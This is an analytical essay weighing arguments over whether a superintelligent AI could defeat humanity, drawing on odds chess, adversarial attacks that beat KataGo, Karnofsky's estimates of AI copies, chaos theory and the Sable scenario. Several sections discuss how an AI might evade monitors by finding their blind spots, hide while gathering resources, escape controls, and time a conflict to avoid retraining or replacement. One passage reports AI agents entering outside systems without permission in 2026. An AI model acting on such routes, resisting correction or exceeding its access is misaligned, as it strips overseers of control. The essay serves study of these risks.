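A superintelligence would presumably plan around the mistakes humans actually make, as Leela does. It could learn about those mistakes from an enormous record of human behaviour, though none of that record covers how people behave when they are fighting a superintelligence. Humans did best in chess by slowing the game down, but in a war the AI might not let them. A war also has no turns, whereas in chess even an engine that thinks thousands of times faster than its opponent makes only one move for each of theirs.

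Odds chess differs from war in two other ways. Both players can see the handicap from the first move, whereas an AI could hide how much it controlled and might acquire more before anyone knew there was a conflict. Leela also has to play whatever position it is given, but an AI that was badly short of resources could delay the conflict until it had more.

### Blind spots in Go and chess

KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, has lost to much weaker opponents who had no advantage like the extra pieces a weaker player needs in odds chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

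The attacking program was not good at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into one particular mistake:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo rates the ring as safe even when it is in danger, and plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker closes the last gaps and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

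KataGo lost less often when it searched longer, but at ten million search steps per move, far more than it normally uses, it still lost 72% of the time. The trick was also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, studied it and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer added examples of such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. For one, they repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the attacks they were designed for, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against KataGo with the extra examples, 81% against the repeatedly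 trained version, and 78% against the different network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

Stockfish has a less serious weakness of this kind. It can misjudge a fortress, a position that the side with fewer pieces sets up and the other side cannot break into. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows one in which White has extra rooks but no way through, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

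According to a commenter there, the problem has lasted because Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in games the program plays against itself. Fortresses are rare in those games, so recognising them has not improved results enough to justify the added complexity. KataGo also learned mainly by playing itself, and it could not learn from positions that never arose in those games. An AI that trained mostly against itself, or in simulations it had made, might have gaps for the same reason.

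People have used fortress-like positions against the odds engines too. In the discussion below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo posted three draws against the version that plays without a rook. He locked the position with pawns and spent most of two games moving his king between two squares. These draws show less than they might seem to, because Leela readily accepts a draw when it is behind, and Restrepo never won. A draw would also do little for humanity in a conflict unless the AI then gave up its aim.

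The attackers in Go needed favourable conditions. Their program played millions of practice games against KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo stayed the same throughout, since it does not learn from the games it loses. Players who face the odds engines also benefit from a fixed opponent. Blass writes in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* that he stopped playing the version without a queen partly because it was too easy to prepare for. His last game began with seven moves he had worked out from earlier games. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, another player describes using an opening line about 250 years old.

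Humans at war with an AI would get no practice games, but they could look for its weaknesses beforehand if they had a copy of it, or of an earlier version, to test as often as they liked. The Go attack gives this idea some support, because it also won a few games against programs the attacker had never practised on. But a superintelligence could study its own failures and change its behaviour, which KataGo cannot do during a match. It could also search for weaknesses in people. Human minds resemble one another and change slowly, so a trick that worked on one person might work on many.

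A blind spot also has to affect the outcome to help the weaker player. Stockfish handles fortresses badly, but it can win almost all its games without ever meeting one. Finding a task that a superintelligence does badly would help humans only if they could make the conflict depend on that task, as the attackers did when they led KataGo into building the ring.

### Luck in a single contest

The weaker side may win without extra material or a clever trick if chance has enough influence on the result. Suppose the stronger player wins 99% of the time when skill alone decides a contest, but that some share of contests depend on a coin toss. If that share is L, the stronger player's chance of winning is:

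0.99 × (1 − L) + 0.5 × L

| Share of contests decided by luck | Stronger player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% |

If luck decides half of all contests, the favourite wins about three times out of four. Its Elo lead shrinks from about 800 points to about 190, although its skill hasn't changed.

The stronger player's advantage grows with the number of contests. The same favourite has an 84% chance of winning a match of three and about a 99% chance of winning a match of 21. Luck therefore matters most when a single contest settles everything. A long war of many separate battles would favour the abler side more than a short war decided by a single event, provided that no early battle was decisive.

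Luck affects the odds engines' results even though chess has no dice. In early 2025 Kaufman reported that the version that starts without a knight had lost only two of its last 1,700 or so games on the board. One of the winners was a strong grandmaster who played nearly forty fast games before he beat it. The engine lost three more games on time because its computer crashed or had too many games to run, so equipment faults caused more of its losses than its opponents' play did. An AI in a conflict would also depend on machines that can fail, but humans could not count on having dozens of attempts, as the grandmaster had, while they waited for a failure at the right moment.

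Luck helps whichever side would otherwise lose, so it helps people only if the AI would otherwise be likely to win. Good planning can reduce the role of luck. A plan with ten steps, each 95% likely to succeed, works only about 60% of the time. If the planner can try each step twice, the figure rises to about 98%, assuming the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That may not be true in a conflict, because a failed first attempt could alert the other side. An AI that could hide its failures would therefore gain much more from backup plans than one that was closely watched.

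Chess players can also play again after a loss, but a defeat for humanity could be permanent, and people who stopped one hostile AI might later face another. If they had an independent 80% chance of winning each of five such conflicts, their chance of winning all five would be about 33%. That chance would be higher if people learned from each conflict, and lower if each new AI was more capable than the last.

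## Whether intelligence turns into physical power

A chess engine that gives odds has to win with the pieces it has left, but an AI with few resources at the start of a conflict could try to acquire more. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether the AI could turn its intelligence into enough physical power before people stopped it.

### What each side starts with

Humans start with nearly everything that armies have needed to win wars in the past.

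| | Humanity | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | about 8.3 billion people | as many copies as it can find computers for |
| Weapons | all of them | only those that people have let it operate |
| Power plants and chip factories | owns, runs and repairs them | depends on them |
| Money | nearly all the world's wealth | what it can earn or obtain from others |
| Hands | its own | robots, and people it pays or persuades |
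| Speed of thought | fixed | rises with computing power |

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this imbalance is the weakest point in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, he argues that a rogue AI, unlike a chess player, would not start with forces equal to its opponent's. It would face governments and companies that already control the essential resources and don't want to give them up.

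The AI would also depend on its opponents. If it killed everyone today, its electricity would soon fail. Its computers would also need cooling and spare parts, and the most advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan. A reader's comment at Understanding AI quotes an earlier article in which Lee observed that few robots can repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

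This dependence protects people better from extinction than from defeat. An AI could get its way while people kept repairing the power lines, either because it paid them or because they needed the electricity too. The dependence may also be temporary. The same reader expected robots to take over such work soon. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that once AI with human-level abilities exists in data centres, the main bottleneck is physical bodies and infrastructure.

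### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could overcome this disadvantage without being cleverer than people, because there would be so many of them. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that AIs with human-like abilities work together to overthrow humanity. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

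His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that it takes 10^30 calculations to train the first human-level AI, and 10^14 calculations per second to run one copy. The computing power that trained the AI could then run copies for a total of:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

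That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky says this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The last figure may understate the copies' labour, since they wouldn't need to sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies could do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

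The inputs are uncertain. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy is about ten times Karnofsky's, which on its own would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. But Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions together would give more copies than his, because she also assumes that training takes more computing power.

The copies would also need a lot of hardware. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 calculations per second and draws about 700 watts. Running 317 million copies at once would take about 32 million of these chips and 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a future AI would need less power, but people would still own the chips and supply the power.

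The same computers couldn't run this many copies of an AI at the enormous speed that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If running a copy 10,000 times faster takes 10,000 times the computing power, they could run about 32,000 copies instead of 317 million.

Karnofsky expects the AI population to grow. The AIs could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research ways to run more copies on each one. To stop people from unplugging them, they would need property where they could operate safely, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent or buy it for them, or make a deal with a government. They might also deceive the company that runs them, so that its servers appeared to be doing the company's work.

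Limiting the number of AIs might not prevent this. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AIs and many idle computers as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that escaped its controls could rent computers through human helpers, run copies of itself on them, and earn money to run more.

Karnofsky argues convincingly that humans may not always outnumber AIs. He is less convincing about how AIs could establish a headquarters, and he calls his examples of what might work necessarily speculative. Three hundred million AIs without bodies could plan a war, but they would still need someone to build and carry the weapons.

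### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence hides this gap. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), they divide intelligence into "capability and power". Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power is how much it can change the world around it.

*Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that compares two views of how people might lose control of AI. In one, greater capability leads almost inevitably to greater power, so safety means keeping control of a system that is already powerful. In the other, which Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, institutions, incentives and regulations can prevent a capable system from becoming powerful. Kapoor also said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems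 need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

Karnofsky could accept this and still expect the AIs to gain power, because he thinks people will make those choices. He expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy, and perhaps to operate robots and weapons, because it is profitable. Thousands of organisations could each give AI systems a little more authority for sensible reasons, without anyone deciding to hand over control of the world. Some of those decisions would be hard to reverse once hospitals and banks relied on the systems.

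Lee supports the distinction with examples from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped create the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their discoveries were useful only because governments could pay for uranium plants and intercept radio messages. Politicians who were less intelligent than the scientists had no trouble staying in charge. The examples show that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but these scientists were on the same side as their leaders and weren't trying to replace them.

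Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that humans owe their power mostly to the knowledge they share and accumulate. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. She finds that intelligence makes much less difference among people in the same society. For example, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

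The income figures are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would differ from people by far more than they differ from one another. Alice's isolation also doesn't apply to an AI that has read most of what people have written. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. Her argument works best against the idea that a single AI, only somewhat smarter than a person, would quickly surpass the technology of a whole society. She points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

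The AI copies Karnofsky describes would be a society of their own. A hundred thousand people working for three years do 300,000 years of work, and the copies could do a thousand times as much in one year. But most of the project's workers built and operated plants, which the copies couldn't do without robots or human employees. Grace adds that an AI's wages might go to its owners, and that humans could deny it legal rights or positions of authority.

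The technology analyst Neil Chilson, quoted by This Is Common Sense, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the connection between intelligence and physical power when they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Under that definition, any intelligent system shapes the world. Defining superintelligence as superiority at mental tasks avoids this problem, but proponents then have to explain how such an AI would gain power.

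An AI would probably need several different abilities to turn its intelligence into physical power. One participant in a discussion of *The bullseye framework* thought that an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant area to conquer the world, which was very unlikely because no human comes near that. Another replied that general-purpose AIs tend to improve at many tasks together, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3. The reply is persuasive for mental tasks, but an AI could be better at all of them and still lack physical resources such as a factory.

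### Waiting for experiments

Even an AI with laboratories and helpers would have to wait for some things to happen. If a project takes a fixed time F that nobody can shorten, plus a time R that a speed-up of k can shorten, then:

total time = F + R/k

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip: two hours travelling on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 1 + 2/10 = 1.2 hours, but no vehicle can cut it to less than one hour.

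In research, the time saved by faster thinking depends mostly on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut it to one year and about three days. If the project instead needed one year of thinking and nine of experiments, the same speed-up would save less than a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the formula but argue that better thinking also shortens the fixed part. A researcher can get more out of old data, build faster equipment, and sometimes find a quicker test or run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each of 15 independent tests gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority answer will be right about 95% of the time. A fast thinker could also combine several experiments into one and untangle the complicated results. When several theories remain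 possible, it could build a machine that works whichever one is true.

Running fifteen tests at once takes more equipment and makes the work easier to notice, and if the tests share a flaw, they will all be wrong. Designing a machine to allow for several theories helps only if the designer has thought of the right one.

The historical examples also support a more modest conclusion than the one drawn from them. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and most of the mapping took place in the last two years. The researchers found ways around their bottlenecks, but they saved only 13% of the planned time, and the plan had already assumed that methods would improve.

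Because each launch is so expensive, engineers spend years thinking through and checking a space probe's design, and they fit equipment they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. Yet the same authors use space probes elsewhere as a warning. As Kraus reports, they point out that a probe's defects often appear only after launch. An AI that built an important machine without testing it would face the same risk.

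General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is a better example for both sides. The companion page says the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until the solar eclipse of 1919. It argues that careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

But Einstein completed general relativity only in November 1915. His 1911 prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight was about half the correct amount. Astronomers tried to test it during an eclipse in 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped one of the expeditions. A successful measurement would have contradicted him. He found the right figure by further thinking, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but even he had believed the wrong one for four years.

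The page also mentions that engineers designed early GPS satellites to work whether or not Einstein was right about time in orbit. The 1977 test satellite had a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They let the clock run uncorrected for about three weeks, saw that it ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched the correction on. Because they had prepared for both possibilities, they didn't need to launch a second satellite, but they still had to make the measurement.

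Lee thinks living things and societies are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, so experiments will remain the bottleneck. He finds support in Yudkowsky and Soares's own book, where they say that if evolution ran again, nobody could predict the specifics of the result "no matter how clever you are". Yet they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since an engineer can build a reliable bridge without predicting where a river will run in a million years. But Lee is right that they need a reason to expect designing life to be more like building the bridge than predicting the river.

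In a discussion below one of his earlier articles at Understanding AI, one participant argued that a million fast AIs could quickly design a rocket, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation has to leave things out, and only a physical test shows whether they mattered. A supplier might also deliver a part that differs from its description. Another participant replied that engineers build new kinds of skyscrapers without needing a few prototypes to collapse first.

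Both are right about their own examples. Builders know from long experience how steel and concrete behave, so they can calculate whether a new tower will stand. Such experience helps less the further a design departs from anything people have tested. An AI could therefore save more time on improved versions of existing machines than on the unfamiliar ones that would surprise people most.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that people debate how capable AIs will become but rarely work out how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AIs and their equipment, and estimating how long the AIs would take to build it. For example, if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build it in a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. If the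 expert-level AIs couldn't, the question would remain open, but people would know what extra ability the cleverer AIs needed.

Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it within weeks. This is the only public analysis of its kind that Epoch AI knows of. If one megawatt of solar power doubled every four weeks, it would match the world's present electricity supply after about 22 doublings, or 20 months. An AI with robots that could build more robots and panels could therefore overcome its material disadvantage quickly. But it would need to get those robots first, and the panels would eventually cover tens of thousands of square kilometres, visible to satellites.

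### Chaos and control

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some things remain unpredictable even for a mind with unlimited computing power. They draw on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the local climate.

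Pinball shows how quickly errors can grow. According to AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers:

uncertainty after n bounces = starting uncertainty × 5^n

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre wide. An error of that size in the ball's starting position grows 244 million times in 12 bounces, to about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper. After that, nobody can predict which bumper the ball will hit next. Measuring the starting position 625 times more precisely would add only four bounces to the forecast. Quantum physics also limits how precisely anyone can measure the ball, so even this improvement eventually becomes impossible.

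Chaos rules out some stories about what an AI could do. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that gives the AI what it wants. If small errors multiply at each step, no amount of intelligence could plan such a chain very far ahead.

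Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but scientists don't yet know how much this affects the brain as a whole. Even if individuals are unpredictable, the average behavior of many people may be predictable, just as climate is easier to predict than next month's weather. Chaos would therefore do little to stop an AI that needed only a few helpers among millions of people.

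*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this argument would also rule out human planning, yet humans make successful plans in the same chaotic world. An AI needs only to find regularities that people have missed, and nobody has shown that few remain. The essay also points out that controlling a chaotic system can be easier than predicting it. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but rapidly vibrating its support can hold it upright.

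Control needs less foresight because a controller can keep correcting its errors. Suppose it measures a position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and errors grow fivefold every second. If it corrects the position every second, the error never grows beyond about five thousandths of a millimetre. If it waits six seconds, the error reaches about 16 millimetres. A reader at Understanding AI quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that speed, prediction and force can partly replace one another. His example is the tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. Its hot gas would escape within milliseconds, but control systems with little intelligence hold it in place by reacting quickly.

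This is a good reply to the claim that chaos would prevent an AI from planning at all. But a tokamak's control system works because engineers have surrounded the gas with powerful magnets and sensors. An AI could steer an army or an economy in the same way only if it already had a great deal of information and many ways to intervene. Unlike the gas in a reactor, people would also try to undo the AI's corrections.

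An AI could often avoid situations that depend on unpredictable events. One reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* observed that good players avoid situations where they would need genius to succeed. Another, in a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a capable planner to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. For example, an AI might prefer slowly accumulating money and computers to fighting a war, because wars are full of accidents. Chaos would then make open conflict less attractive to the AI but do little to stop it from gaining influence beforehand.

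### Early discovery

An AI that gathered resources slowly would have to stay hidden for longer. Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously check a more advanced AI's memories, emails and other output for signs of malice. These monitors wouldn't need to be very good if a plan had many steps. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of detecting each of 300 steps, the AI would have about a 5% chance of completing them all undetected. But the chances would not be independent if the monitor had a blind spot, which a clever AI would look for.

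Having many copies could also make secrecy harder. If each of a million copies had a one in 100,000 chance of accidentally revealing the plan, about ten would be expected to do so. Identical copies might all avoid the same mistakes, but they would be working for different users on different tasks. Karnofsky's population would therefore be strongest once it no longer had to hide.

Kraus criticises the story of Sable, the AI that takes over the world in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for assuming that people stay inattentive. In the story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Kraus expects the years before superintelligence to include visible disruptions, such as job losses, scams and attacks by people using AI, which could lead governments to regulate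 and monitor AI more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says assessing that claim would take a book of its own.

People could prepare some defences without knowing how an AI would attack. They could keep manual controls on power stations, store spare parts, and make sure hospitals and armies can work for a time without computer networks. These measures help against many kinds of attack, so they partly address the problem that nobody can list the AI's strategies. They cost money every year, though, and companies have reasons to remove manual controls they never use.

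Discovery would not be enough if people could no longer act on it. Karnofsky thinks an AI headquarters could gain enough human allies and destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Its intentions might also stay unclear until late. And if the economy depended on the AIs, switching them off could do great damage, so officials would need strong evidence before doing so.

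### Other AIs on the human side

Lee points out that a person can avoid humiliation against a chess program by playing the moves another copy of it recommends. Each side should then score about half the points. He applies the same idea to a conflict between humans and an AI. To win, the AI would have to be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the best humans, and rival companies to catch up within months.

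Grace agrees that AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools. An AI image generator would have seemed far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using AI tools in late 2022. She thinks independent AI agents would keep their advantage mainly in rapid interactions and quickly changing strategic situations. A conflict could easily be such a situation. If human commanders had to approve each of their AI's recommendations, the other side might act many times before the commanders finished reading one.

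Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the AIs on every side had goals unlike those of humans and preferred to work with one another. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans, so more AIs would make the situation worse. His argument assumes that the AIs would coordinate, so it isn't evidence that they would. Kraus replies that even imperfectly aligning AIs with human interests might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

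How much rival AIs would help depends on how independent they were. Suppose five systems each had an 80% chance of exposing a plot. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one exposed it would be 99.97%. If similar training had taught them the same habits, so that either all of them exposed it or none did, the chance would be 80%. Five products from different companies might be safer than five copies of one product, but nobody has measured by how much.

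### When the AI can choose the moment

Proponents answer many of these objections by saying that a capable AI would avoid open conflict until it expected to win. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people who dislike their government mostly avoid doomed attacks, then rise up together when they see a real chance. Until then, the AIs would do useful work, and people would reward them with more computers and responsibility. He expects some warning signs but thinks fighting could break out quickly. If he is right, humanity's present advantages are a poor guide to which side would be stronger when a conflict begins.

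Waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developers might retrain it, replace it or discover its intentions. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning now and would have a 70% chance next year, but has only a 25% chance of surviving unchanged until then. Its chance of winning by waiting is 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5%, so it would do better to act now. Regular replacement and close monitoring could therefore lead an AI to act while it is still weak. The defenders would be more likely to win, but they would have to fight sooner.

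In 2026, AI agents accessed the systems of outside organisations without permission during tests. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes such an intrusion, and Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported intrusions by Anthropic's models. People found the intrusions and stopped the agents.

Critics can point out that the agents failed to stay hidden and that humans could still shut them down. Proponents can reply that people found out only after the agents had got into the outside systems, and that these agents were far less capable than a superintelligence. An AI patient enough to wait for a good opportunity would leave no such incidents to find, so people can infer little from these cases about how many careful agents they would catch.

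## Judging an argument that names no method

Sceptics often ask how a superintelligence would win, and proponents have no comfortable answer. If they name no method, they seem to be appealing to magic. If they describe one, critics attack its weakest step, and proponents reply that the real AI would find something better. That reply follows from the premises, but it seems to mean that no failed example can count against the argument.

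Failed examples should in fact count against it a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone is 80% sure a superintelligence would have a way to win. She thinks that if such a way exists, experts have a 30% chance of describing one that survives criticism. If none exists, they have a 5% chance of describing one that merely seems to work. When the experts try and fail, Bayes' rule gives:

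(0.8 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95) = about 75%

Her confidence falls by only five points because she never expected the experts to succeed. But it has to fall at least a little if their success would have raised it.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a method in their 2025 book, in a story about an AI called Sable, which Scott Alexander retells in his review on Astral Codex Ten. A company called Galvanic builds Sable, which gets smarter the more computers it runs on. While solving mathematics problems, Sable begins to plan in terms that the AI monitoring it does not recognise. It passes its aims on to a weaker version that Galvanic releases to the public. Some copies of that version steal Sable itself, pay for computers to run it, recruit human helpers and hold back rival companies.

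Sable still needs people to maintain its computers, so it does not kill everyone at once. It releases a disease, and people give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. It also takes over the work of those who fall ill. Humans die once it can manage without them.

Alexander calls the book impressive but thinks this part reads like needlessly dramatic science fiction. He objects mainly to the "parallel scaling" that lets Sable improve so suddenly, which he thinks turns a world of competing AIs that improve over years into one where a single AI becomes dangerous almost overnight. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a leap likely, they should argue for it, because this is where they and more moderate people disagree. He also thinks each new twist gives readers another reason to stop believing the story. He prefers *AI 2027*, which he helped write, where companies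 gradually hand the economy to AI because doing so is profitable.

AI in Context's video retelling of the story leaves out parallel scaling and Sable's human-like long-term memory. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. The story can therefore work without a particular invention. But in the book, these advances also explain why no other AI can match Sable, so a version without them needs another explanation or has to give Sable rivals.

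In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the authors say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, but readers would have found that harder to believe. The book describes the ending, however, as their best guess at what is physically possible.

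*Why did you pick this setup?* also argues that a realistic story would sound less plausible than the Sable story. It imagines someone trying to explain social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. They would have found a true account absurd. This is a fair warning against rejecting the Sable story because it sounds strange, and equally against accepting it because it sounds convincing.

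### What a story can prove

A good scenario sets a lower bound on what is possible. If one route would give a superintelligence a 10% chance of winning, its overall chance is at least 10%, because it could take that route and might know a better one. (It would have to find the route first, but it presumably could if a human author did.)

A plan sets such a bound only if its steps would work in reality. An author can write that a guard believes a lie or that a disease behaves exactly as its designer intended, and nothing in the story tests either claim. The most ordinary parts of Sable's plan therefore set the firmest bound. People already earn money online, rent computers and hire strangers, so an AI as capable as they are could probably do the same. The disease sets a much weaker bound, because the story assumes that Sable can design it.

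A scenario is a poor forecast even when every step is possible, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more likely, because its probability is multiplied by the chance of that detail given the rest, which cannot exceed 1. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely.

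People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although an invasion was only one way a break could happen. The story of Sable may make some readers overconfident in the same way.

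By the same rule, critics may achieve little by refuting a detail. If Sable could not have rented computers in one country, it might have rented them in another. A criticism matters more when it concerns something the AI could not replace. Alexander's objection to the sudden leap is an example, because many plans would fail if another AI of similar ability opposed them.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. They say such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align with human wishes or unrealistically powerless. But a detailed story of human victory is as unlikely to come true as a detailed story of defeat, so writing one would show only that humans could win.

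### Many routes and shared conditions

The outcome can be easier to predict than the path if many paths lead to it. Suppose there are ten independent routes to victory, each with a 10% chance of working. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9^10 = about 65%

Someone could correctly judge that each route would probably fail and still be wrong to conclude that the AI would probably lose. But the AI benefits fully from having many routes only if it can tell in advance which one works, or can try one after another. If it has to choose blindly and gets only one attempt, its chance is still 10%.

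The calculation also changes if the routes have something in common. Suppose every route needs the same condition, which holds with probability c, and that each route then works with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten works is:

c × (1 − (1 − q)^10)

In each row of the following table, any single route has a 10% chance of working.

| Chance that the shared condition holds (c) | Chance that each route then works (q) | Chance that at least one route works |
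|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

If every route to defeating humanity depends on the same condition, the AI's chance of success cannot exceed the probability of that condition, however many routes there are. For example, if every route requires that no rival AI intervene, and the chance that none does is 20%, the AI would have at most a 20% chance of success, even with a thousand unknown routes.

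Yudkowsky and Soares think ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and they sketch three other beginnings. In one, researchers find a better way for AIs to learn. In another, progress stalls for years before a breakthrough. In the last, AI gradually spreads through the economy until, one ordinary day, it could push humans aside. These beginnings describe different ways for AI to become strong enough to win, but they aren't independent reasons to think it would win. A hundred stories that varied only the beginning would therefore add little to the argument.

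Almost any route would require some secrecy, computing power and physical reach, so the model with shared conditions is more realistic than the one with ten independent routes. But the AI could meet each condition in several ways, so its chances are not necessarily low. For example, it could get computing power by renting computers, stealing access to them, or using the ones its owners provide.

If each of the three conditions had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be about 51%. But they probably aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to hide would probably also be good at obtaining money and computers. If the three always held or failed together, the chance of all three holding would be 80%.

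An unknown method would help the AI most if it removed a condition that all the known methods share. For example, an AI that could win in a few minutes would need much less secrecy. If the AI has no such method, people who want to reduce its chances would do better to make it harder to obtain computing power unnoticed than to defend against imagined plans one at a time.

### RAND's list of known threats

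Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, took the opposite approach in 2025 by asking whether an AI could use any known threat to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

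The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Its threshold was human extinction, so even the collapse of civilisation did not count. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

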